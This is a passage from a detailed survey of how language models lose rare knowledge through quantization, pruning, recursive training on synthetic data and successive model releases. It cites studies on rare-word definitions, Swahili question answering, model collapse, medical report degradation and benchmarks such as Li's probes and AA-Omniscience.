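Losses can be large even when average accuracy looks stable. Under mild compression, including one of the 4-bit methods, the models got wrong 22% to 35% of the PopQA questions they had answered correctly before compression. Their median confidence in the new wrong answers was often between 0.4 and 0.6, so users could not rely on the models' confidence to detect a loss.

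### Rare words that a model writes but cannot define

*Saying, Not Knowing* studied smaller models and found greater damage to rare items. The researchers tested 27 open models, with 350 million to 14 billion parameters, on 429 rare English words such as "pusillanimous". They asked each model to use each word in sentences and, separately, to define it, then repeated both tests on versions compressed to as little as 2.6 bits per parameter.

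Before quantization, Granite 4.0 1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The 2.6-bit version replied that the word might be a misspelling, but when asked to use it, still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Across all 429 words, the model included the requested word in 91% of cases before quantization and 89% after, while its correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. Someone who read only its sentences might not notice that it could no longer define many of the words.

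All eight models with fewer than two billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of their definitions at the strongest compression. Each lost a larger share of its definitions for rare words than for common ones, and the difference was significant in six. The smallest model lost 47% of its definitions for rare words and 3% for common ones. Most models above about three billion parameters lost no more than 14%, although four with three to four billion did much worse, and three of those became unusable. The standard 4-bit version showed no significant loss for any model with at least a billion parameters. This is reassuring for home users because Ollama, a popular program for running models, downloads a 4-bit version of several models by default.

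These results need not conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who tested larger models and ranked subjects by page views instead of words by frequency. An advantage of the word test is that a few lucky guesses could not have inflated the retention rates much, because the uncompressed models defined 62% to 94% of the rare words correctly.

But rare words are far more common than rare facts. The typical word in the set appears about 220 times per billion words, which would be about two million times in ten trillion words of training text. Many facts about a disease with a hundred patients would appear far less often, so the test may understate how easily a small model loses such facts.

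Two models with nearly the same rise in perplexity could differ widely in how much they lost. Compression to 2.6 bits raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 48% for the Granite model and 45% for Qwen2.5 7B, but Granite lost 44% of its definitions and Qwen lost 4%.

### A loss in Swahili that multiple choice conceals

Some of the largest uneven losses are between languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half of Qwen3-8B's parameters to zero with WANDA, a standard pruning method. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The model was given a passage containing the answer, so the fall reflects a weaker ability to read or answer in Swahili, not a loss of stored facts.

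The model also answered the same questions with four options to choose from. Of the Swahili questions it had answered correctly in both formats before pruning, 39% were ones it could afterward answer only when it saw the options, compared with 50% for Bengali and 12% for English. Lucky guesses can't account for most of these, because guessing among four options would leave three questions wrong in both formats for each lucky answer, and few questions were wrong in both.

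After pruning, the first token of the correct answer usually dropped only slightly in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. When asked when people discovered the Azores, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", but the pruned model still ranked the first token of the correct answer third. Across all the questions that the pruned model could no longer answer without being given options, the median rank was 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the original model had already failed.

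When the pruned model generated ten varied answers to each question it had failed, at least one was correct for 59% of the Swahili questions but only 12% of those in Bengali and Telugu. Adding one worked example cut the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Most of the Swahili loss was therefore a failure to produce the answer, while more of the loss in Bengali and Telugu may be permanent. The smaller Qwen3 models did worse on multiple choice as well, so pruning probably destroyed more of their ability.

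### Contrary evidence on low-resource languages

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Multilingual scores often fell more than knowledge scores, but low-resource languages, which have little training text, did not consistently lose more than high-resource ones.

Half of the multilingual score comes from a test of social bias, so the table instead compares the retention rates of compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and on Global-MMLU-Lite, a similar test in 14 languages.

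| Compression | MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| WANDA, half of the parameters | 66% | 73% |
| SparseGPT pruning, half of the parameters | 79% | 83% |
| AWQ quantization, 4 bits | 100% | 97% |
| GPTQ quantization, 4 bits | 100% | 88% |
| Pruning, then distillation to half size | 94% | 76% |

On this comparison, GPTQ and pruning followed by distillation did extra harm to other languages, but pruning alone did not. A developer who checked the distilled model only on MMLU would have seen a small drop and missed a drop four times as large across the 14 languages.

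Both tests are multiple choice, which may also explain why low-resource languages showed no extra loss. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the damage from pruning appeared mainly in open answers. Also, a model that already scores close to 25% in a language can't fall far on a four-option test, because guessing would give about the same score. Similarly, according to *Saying, Not Knowing*, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found that compression lowered automatic benchmark scores in Japanese by 1.7%, while human judges of realistic tasks recorded a drop of 16%.

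The guessing floor also explains at least part of the contrast in von Rad and colleagues' main conclusion, that compression preserves knowledge much better than reasoning. The strictest WANDA setting left Llama with 27.6% on MMLU, barely above chance, yet the model's overall knowledge score was 61% of the original. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has no answer options and therefore no such floor. The model's accuracy on it fell from 76.8% to 19.5% when half of its parameters were removed in the less strict way.

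Even so, the fall in mathematics is real. It is compatible with the idea that reasoning fits into a small model, because a small model can learn to reason if a developer trains it to, whereas deleting parameters from a finished model breaks procedures it already has. One error in a long solution is enough to make the answer wrong.

### Choosing calibration text, and testing each size

Changing the calibration text can prevent some of the damage. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated the pruning of Llama on mathematics and science questions instead of web pages, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. Wen and colleagues got better results on both multiple-choice and open questions when they calibrated with text in several languages instead of English alone, although results on open questions remained far worse. A developer could also add text from a rare domain, but this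 could harm other abilities. Quantizing Qwen2.5 7B with the reasoning questions as calibration text cut its score on HellaSwag from about 80% to 55%.

Larger models usually tolerate compression better, but not in every respect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied how models recall a name from earlier in a sentence, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers disabled some of the components that retrieve the name and measured how much the rest of the network compensated. At the same level of damage, a 410-million-parameter model compensated completely, but in a 12-billion-parameter model about three-quarters of the damage reached the output. Quantizing or pruning the components gave a similar pattern. The result may not hold for facts stored in the model, since these components retrieve names from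 the prompt. A developer who has found no losses in a compressed model should still repeat the tests on a larger model compressed in the same way.

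## Loss through synthetic training data

In distillation, a student model can learn from its teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Synthetic data contains only finished text, so a rare fact either appears in it or doesn't. Developers now train on large amounts of synthetic data. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Synthetic text also enters training data by accident, because people publish model output online and developers collect it with the rest of the web.

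### How a topic can vanish by chance

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 documents in a collection is about a certain rare disease. A model learns from the collection and writes 10,000 new documents, covering each topic in its original proportion. The next model trains only on those documents and writes another 10,000, and so on. On average, one document in the first new set covers the disease, but the probability that none does is

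(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Later models then have nothing from which to learn about the disease. If two or three documents happen to cover it, each gives it a separate chance of surviving the next round. The probability *q*ₙ that the topic has vanished after *n* generations therefore follows

*q*ₙ₊₁ = e^(*q*ₙ − 1)

Starting from *q*₀ = 0, this gives 37% after one generation, 53% after two and 73% after five.

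The average across many such topics stays at one document per topic, because the topics that survive five generations have an average of 3.7 documents each. A developer who tracked only the total share of text about rare diseases would see no change while nearly three-quarters of the diseases disappeared from the text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) equates this process with Wright–Fisher drift, which causes small populations to lose rare gene variants.

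A topic that starts with ten documents has only a 4% chance of vanishing within five generations. Pretraining collections hold billions of documents, so chance alone endangers only topics that appear in a handful of documents. The example also treats each model as a perfect copy of its training data. Real models give some probability to text they have never seen, so a lost topic could occasionally return. But a model is unlikely to guess the right gene for a disease.

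### Likely words and clean text

Developers rarely sample words at the exact probabilities a model assigns them. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the most probable next words, up to a total probability of, say, 95%, which can rule out the name of an obscure gene. Lowering the temperature also favours common words. At a temperature of 0.7, a word with a 1% probability becomes about 350 times less likely than a word with a 60% probability, rather than 60 times.

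Quality filters can have the same effect if they reject documents with unusual words or formats. Suppose sampling settings and filtering together halve the topic's share in every generation. The table shows the probability that the topic has vanished.

| Generations | One document at first, chance alone | One document at first, share halved | Ten documents at first, chance alone | Ten documents at first, share halved |
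|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 53% | 82% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 5 | 73% | 98% | 4% | 81% |

Writing more documents protects a topic against bad luck, but it does nothing to stop the steady fall in the topic's share.

### The first studies of model collapse

*Model collapse* is the narrowing of what models produce when each trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea widely known. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail, from late collapse, in which its output has little in common with the original data. It attributes the losses to errors from finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training methods.

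Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue every passage. In each later round, they fine-tuned the original model on the previous generation's continuations. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, so the bias towards likely words affected the results as well as chance. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, average perplexity worsened only slightly.

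Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what a missing tail does to later models. They assume that the topic ranked *i* appears in proportion to 1/*i*^*β*. A generator trained on *T*₀ documents then covers roughly the *k* most common topics, where *k* = *T*₀^(1/*β*). If a new model trains on *T* documents from that generator, its error on real data is roughly

*E* ≈ *T*^(−(1 − 1/*β*)) + *k*^(−(*β* − 1))

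If *β* = 1.5 and the generator was trained on a million documents, *k* is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, raising *T* from a million to a billion cuts the first term from 1% to 0.1%. The second term stays at 1%, because more text from the same generator doesn't cover the missing topics. With several generations of the same size, the errors add up.

Real data eventually removes this limit. If 2% of the documents are real, the theory predicts that the error will start falling again at about 50 million documents. By then the mix contains a million real documents, as many as the generator learned from. In this simple model, only the real documents contribute to the tail. When Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages, each generation's text was less useful than the last. Mixing in 2% real text greatly reduced the damage.

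Their theory also implies that adding real documents on only the rarest topics is "worthless" if it leaves a gap just beyond the generator's cut-off. That is true of the average error, which the gap dominates, but the added documents still help a doctor whose patient has one of the diseases they cover.

### Does keeping real data protect the tail?

People who doubt that models will collapse usually point out that nobody deletes the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of keeping it by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, error on the test stories rose with every generation. When the output was added to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. An equally large but wholly synthetic dataset still made the models worse, though more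 slowly, so the amount of data did not explain the difference.

They also proved a version of this result for linear models. If new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens the mathematics for similar simple models, showing that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use.

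These results concern average error. In the same paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, and accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The later models still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. This is a loss from the tail despite accumulation, which is supposed to prevent collapse, although the image model was a simple kind.

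Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require average error to rise, to rise catastrophically or to grow without limit. Others refer to shrinking variety, merged or missing categories, invented content, a lower return on extra data, or the disappearance of rare data. Researchers have disagreed about whether one graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse.

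Schaeffer and colleagues argue that catastrophic collapse is unlikely because developers keep real data and improve their filters. But they expect models to lose some of the tail, and say nobody knows how much or how fast. They also note that researchers had not worked out how accumulation affects any measure other than average error.

They calculate that chance alone would take trillions of generations to reduce web-scale data to a single repeated item. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise conclude that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when samples are large. But a topic with only one document in the collection still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the collection is.

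In the worked example, accumulation keeps the original document about the disease in the data for good, but the disease's share of the data still shrinks. If each model writes about the disease half as often as its training data does, and adds as many documents as the original collection held, the disease's expected share after five generations is 45% of what it was. If new data replaced old, that figure would be 3%, and the disease would probably have disappeared from the data.

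Keeping a fixed share of real data in the training mix may not stop the narrowing either. In *SIGMA* (2026), every generation restarted from the same base model and trained on a constant mix of real and synthetic text, but the variety of the output still shrank slightly but steadily over 50 generations. *SIGMA* measured variety from numerical representations of sentences, so its result is weak evidence about the loss of particular facts. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a more relevant target, the probability that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level.

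### When dilution becomes a complete loss

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that diluting a domain's documents with other text can prevent a model from learning the domain at all, even if the documents are still there. They mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a birthplace. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% when biographies made up 40%.

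Longer training barely helped a 70-million-parameter model, which still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times when biographies made up 20% of the training data. Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for the model's limited capacity. If each biography comes up too rarely, the model always reduces its total error more by using that capacity to store general patterns from the web text.

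The threshold of 30% to 40% applies only to this experiment, in which the biography text was split among 1.28 million invented people. Learning depends on how often each fact appears. In a further test, the frequency needed to learn a fact fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to 1/*M*^1.15, where *M* is the number of parameters. A model a tenth of the size would need a fact to appear about 14 times as often. Results on PopQA fit this pattern, since larger models within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families generally learned facts about less popular subjects.

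A model can therefore lose a rare domain even if its developer deletes nothing. Adding 10 trillion synthetic tokens to 10 trillion real ones halves the share of every topic the new text omits. Facts well above the threshold would survive, but those just above it might not. Real domains mix facts of many frequencies, so a whole domain probably won't vanish at once the way the uniform biographies did. The effect also doesn't require an extreme amount of training. The 410-million-parameter models saw about 80 tokens per parameter, only twice the ratio for the largest K2-Horizon model.

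Gu and colleagues tried two remedies. They first discarded some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often. With the full set, raising the biographies' share to 30% harmed the model's general abilities and still left recall near zero. Keeping a random half raised recall across the whole set to 37%, with little harm to general abilities. Because this method leaves out half the people, a developer of a medical model could hardly do the same with diseases. They also tried adding compact versions of the facts, such as a line with a person's name, birth date and occupation. For real Wikipedia biographies, adding lines equal to 30% of the original text led the model to learn 20 times as many facts.

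### Medical records with no real data

The most detailed evidence on rare cases comes from medicine. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if medical models trained on records written by earlier models. Nearly a third of nonfederal US hospitals used generative AI in 2024, so some AI-generated text is already entering patient records.

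The main text experiment began with 216,307 chest X-ray reports by radiologists. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the reports and had it write new ones. They then reset the model to its original parameters, fine-tuned it only on the new reports, and repeated the process through four synthetic generations. The resets kept damage to the parameters from building up across generations, so any growing decline had to come through the text.

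The vocabulary of the reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth generation, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. In a separate set of 790 hospital notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222. These counts cover only what the models wrote, so they could miss knowledge the models still stored. However, perplexity on real notes also rose 45-fold, which means the models had become much worse at predicting real records.

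Another model wrote reports from 9,781 real X-rays, and each generation learned from the previous generation's reports. Every generation still had the images, but by the fourth, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report gives the all-clear despite a critical finding, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average detection of five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%.

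Some of the figures conflict. He and colleagues say that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. They also say that the model eventually diagnosed a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images, and that it called 95.2% of images normal. They give the fall in an overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the model's reports had clearly become repetitive and unreliable.

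Image generators also lost variety after they were trained on 5,534 X-rays and then on their own output. They produced fewer images showing pneumonia, while enlarged hearts stayed common. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%.

Several quality measures improved as the content got worse:

- In the remedy experiments, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, where 1 is the best possible score, and 211.5 on real ones.
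- Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, learned from 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.
- In discharge instructions, the number of medical terms more than tripled because the text grew longer. Useful advice, such as when to take a medicine, fell by 85% per thousand words.

Two doctors edited 100 discharge summaries until they were safe to use, without knowing which model generation had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the last two generations.

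The main experiments used no real text after the first generation. A hospital that retrained a model would almost certainly include records written by doctors, and He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be slower. The results show how training on synthetic text can remove rare findings and which measures fail to detect the loss, but not how fast it would happen in practice.

### What adding real data restored

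He and colleagues tested remedies on a smaller set of 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The table shows perplexity on real reports after four generations, up or down from an initial value of about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to five times as many reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with quality filtering | 8.1 |
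| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Replacing a quarter of the synthetic reports with real ones prevented almost 99% of the rise in average perplexity. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the synthetic-only figure varied enormously between measurements.

Vocabulary did not recover in the same way. It fell from 6,025 words to 62 after training on synthetic reports alone, and to 43 with 25% real data. If the two counts are comparable, a modest amount of real data brought average error back down but left the model's writing as narrow as without it. This is the study's strongest sign that average error is a poor guide to how well a model retains rare content, though vocabulary is only a rough measure of rare findings.

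More synthetic text preserved slightly more words, 84 instead of 62, but made perplexity worse. Losses due to chance should shrink as samples grow, so something else probably caused most of the damage. The sampling settings are an obvious possible cause, because the team used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling at 95%, which both make rare words less likely to be generated.

The quality filter kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured real reports that were far from typical. With 25% real data, the filter raised the final vocabulary from 43 words to 93. Favouring unusual real reports probably helps preserve rare findings, because a filter that only rewards similarity to real data can contribute to their loss.

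### Filtering against an incomplete reference

A hospital might filter synthetic patient records by comparing them with its own. If it has never treated a certain rare disease, the filter would reject even a correct record of that disease, because the record would look unlike anything in the hospital's files. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. They assume that data follows a bell-shaped distribution and that each generation keeps only the samples closest to a target, which in this example represents the hospital's typical patient.

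Without selection, accumulating the data preserves most of its variety. With 200 new samples per generation, their formula gives a long-run variance of about 99% of the original on average. With selection, the variance falls towards zero even though the original data is still in the collection, because near-identical samples make up a growing share of it. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slower.

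Most filters for web text don't compare documents with one typical example, so the theory overstates their effect. The theory applies best to small institutions that choose synthetic data by its similarity to their own data. Qiao and colleagues propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their records. In their experiments, the shared reference reduced the loss of variety, but it can't preserve examples of a disease that none of the institutions has seen.

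### Rephrased text and designed cases

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page, from textbook-style data, which a model composes itself. A model composing a textbook can include only what it recalls, but a model rephrasing a page about Kufor-Rakeb syndrome has the gene's name in its input, so the rare fact can survive even if the model would never have produced it unprompted. Most synthetic pretraining data doesn't come from a chain of models writing freely. For example, about 6.5 trillion of the tokens generated for Trinity Large came from methods built on rephrasing.

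Rephrasing can still lose rare facts if the developer rephrases only popular or well-written pages, or if the model replaces an unusual detail with a general statement. *K2-Horizon* warns that synthetic data on this scale "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns". The team removed broken text but left most of the rest unchecked, arguing that strict checks would reduce variety and that a wrong final answer spoils only a few tokens in a long solution. With a rare fact, however, the few wrong tokens may be the only ones that state the fact.

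Average scores suggest that training on rephrased text improves a model's knowledge. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rephrased pages to the best real ones raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. Because this score combines several tests, including MMLU and TriviaQA, a loss of rare facts could go unnoticed.

Gains in a short experiment also may not last in longer training. The developers of Alice AI, a family of models trained on a large amount of Russian text, rewrote factual pages in several forms to help their models learn the contents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer runs on a much larger collection did not bring the expected gains on factual tests and sometimes scored below shorter runs. The larger collection may have diluted the factual material, and the team responded by rewriting a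 wider range of factual pages.

Synthetic data can improve a model's rare knowledge if developers design it for that purpose. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model trained on real case reports and on invented cases built around the known features of each disease. The developers chose which diseases to cover instead of letting a model generate the most probable cases. The real reports covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding the invented cases raised coverage to 32.8% and diagnostic accuracy on those diseases by about 7 percentage points, though about two-thirds of them still had no cases. A model trained only on invented cases reached 39.1% accuracy overall, compared with 37.6% for one trained only on real reports.

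## What successive released models show

In experiments, fine-tuning, compression and synthetic data can all make a model lose rare knowledge, but no public test has shown that a commercial model lost facts it had stored. Several released versions have given fewer correct answers about obscure facts than their predecessors, and others have given more. Many of the versions that gave fewer correct answers also refused to answer more often.

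### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave GPT-4 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March 2023 and 2.4% of the time in June. The June version also explained its answers less and refused harmful requests more often. OpenAI conceded that performance on some tasks might have got worse, although most of its own measures had improved.

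Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that GPT-4 had ever been very good at recognising primes. Kapoor suggested that fine-tuning had only changed its default answer from "yes" to "no". This was speculation, but the test couldn't rule it out, because every number in it was prime. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. If half the numbers had not been prime, both would have scored 50%.

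A test of rare facts can mislead in the same way if a new version declines to answer questions that the old one would have guessed at.

### Facts known at a given size

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes provide the longest record of rare-fact recall. Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted the equation

accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log₁₀ *N* + *β*₂ *t*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *t* is the release date in months. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how much more a newer model knows than an older one of the same size.

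Li compared the estimated monthly change in accuracy with a prediction from the "Densing Law", an observed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. If that held for rare facts, a new model would match one twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the size adds about 4.5 points on the probes, so accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The estimate was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

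Over the whole period, that is a gain of about 4 points, while the Densing Law predicts 42. The interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 11, so the data rule out rapid progress but not slow progress. Li's filter biases the result in favour of newer models, because it removed questions that the stronger and mostly newer reference models had lost. Newer models may also refuse more often, which would bias the result against them.

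Headline benchmarks behaved very differently. The table shows the monthly change at a fixed size, using scores that developers published for open models.

| Test | Models with a published score | Change per month, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 |

SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, is the closest of the four to a test of rare knowledge. Its near-zero trend agrees with Li's result, but ten models are too few to establish much. Developers had published MMLU scores for three times as many of these models.

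At a given size, rare knowledge stayed roughly level while other abilities improved, so a developer can replace a model with a smaller one that does better on the headline tests. But Li's main fit predicts that a successor half as large would score about 5 points lower on rare facts. On GPQA Diamond, a year of progress adds 24 points at a fixed size, which probably more than offsets the effect of the smaller size on that benchmark.

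A model's knowledge of rare facts seems to depend more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses for each token. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, a design that divides much of the network into groups of parameters and uses only a few groups for each token. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy on the probes, and the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, explained 41%. Speed and price depend heavily on active parameters, so a successor can run as fast and cost the same as its predecessor while having much less room for rare facts.

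### Rises and falls within one family

Li also tested closed models, including many successive versions from the same developer. These are some of the larger changes between versions, and one pair that barely differed.

| Older and newer version | Score on Li's probes, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B to GLM-5 | 50.6 to 73.7 | +23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | 51.1 to 73.5 | +22.4 |
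| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 72.3 to 82.6 | +10.3 |
| Grok-3 to Grok-4 | 76.8 to 76.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 68.6 to 65.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 75.8 to 68.7 | −7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5 | 54.3 to 47.1 | −7.2 |
| Grok-4 to Grok-4.20 | 76.6 to 69.3 | −7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | 72.6 to 51.1 | −21.5 |

With about 1,300 usable questions, a change of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. The other changes are too large to be chance, but they measure correct answers rather than stored facts.

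The largest fall, in the fifth of Li's seven tiers of difficulty, is the easiest to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in that tier and Sonnet 4 refused 85%, so Sonnet 4 couldn't get more than 15% right, whatever knowledge it had. Li thinks it probably still had the knowledge to answer many of the questions, but accepts that the older model's success doesn't prove this.

Li gives the same explanation for most other recent declines, and it is plausible for the Claude models. It is less certain for a model like GPT-5.1, whose 7-point fall could come from refusals, lost facts or both.

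Refusal rates also vary widely between models, even those from one developer. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer correctly in the three hardest tiers, it gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time and declined the rest of the time. The small GPT-5 models gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases. Someone who switched from a model that nearly always guesses to one that rarely does would lose the old model's lucky guesses, as well as any correct answers that the new model could give but withholds.

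A real loss of knowledge is most likely when a model's successor is smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2% and GPT-4o mini scored 55.4%. Li attributes the drop to the newer model's smaller size, though OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

Models whose scores rose may have lost answers too. GPT-5.5 gained 10 points on the probes, yet on other tests Xu and Wu found that it had reliably lost some of the answers GPT-5.4 gave. Li has published every model's raw responses, so anyone can count the lost and gained answers for each pair of models in the table. But Li asked each question only once, so some of the apparent losses would be noise.

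### Accuracy and abstention on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers more recent commercial models. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

The benchmark reports three figures. *Accuracy*, *A*, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate*, *H*, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The index, called the net score since October 2026, subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones:

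index = 100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*))

The index can rise a lot without any gain in knowledge. If a model's accuracy stays at 60% while its hallucination rate falls from 92% to 51%, the index rises from 23 to 40. Accuracy is therefore more useful for tracking rare knowledge, though refusals can still lower it.

For each model update, the table shows AA-Omniscience results alongside a headline result for the newer version. The *Intelligence Index* is Artificial Analysis' average over a range of benchmarks, and *GDPval-AA* rates models on realistic office work.

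| Update | Headline result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 first on GDPval-AA | Almost unchanged | 61% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Intelligence Index up from 47 to 53 | Up 4 points | 92% to 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 tied for first on the Intelligence Index | 65% to 67% | Not compared |

The results for Opus 4.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026) show no sign of a loss in average recall. Both models gave wrong answers less often, and neither became noticeably less accurate. Artificial Analysis lists 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, a difference that could easily be chance.

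On Li's probes, Opus 4.7's score fell from 73.5% to 67.6% without thinking and from 75.1% to 69.8% with thinking. Its additional abstentions seem to have replaced mostly wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but on Li's questions it also gave fewer correct answers. Li's harder tiers include much more obscure facts, and Opus 4.7 may have lost some of those or become too cautious about them. The two tests also use different instructions, which can affect how readily a model declines to answer.

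The best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, and Fable 5.1 had the highest in September, at 67%. This is consistent with Li's flat trend, which compares models of the same size, because the leading models may have become larger.

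In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience test. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* warns that most models now score lower because the questions changed, so an older model's score on the first edition isn't comparable with a newer model's score on the second. Like other tests that drop their easy questions, the new edition is also less useful for detecting lost knowledge.

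Its results do show how much abstention can affect a ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. Fable 5.1 has a net score of only 46 but answers 68% of the questions correctly. A user who chose Gemini 4 Carbon over Fable 5.1 would get fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the rising scores. Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets ranked the models almost identically.

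A steady average on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge of rare domains. The original set has about 143 questions per topic, too few to detect a 5-point fall in a single topic. Artificial Analysis also chose the topics for their economic importance, which leaves out most small languages and obscure periods of history.

### The fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

Among recent flagship models, GPT-5.2 comes closest to showing a silent loss. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) presented it as the company's most capable series for professional work, with record scores on many benchmarks. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports that the model tied for first on the Intelligence Index, with 73 points (on an earlier scale than the one in the table). But its AA-Omniscience index was −4, compared with +2 for GPT-5.1.

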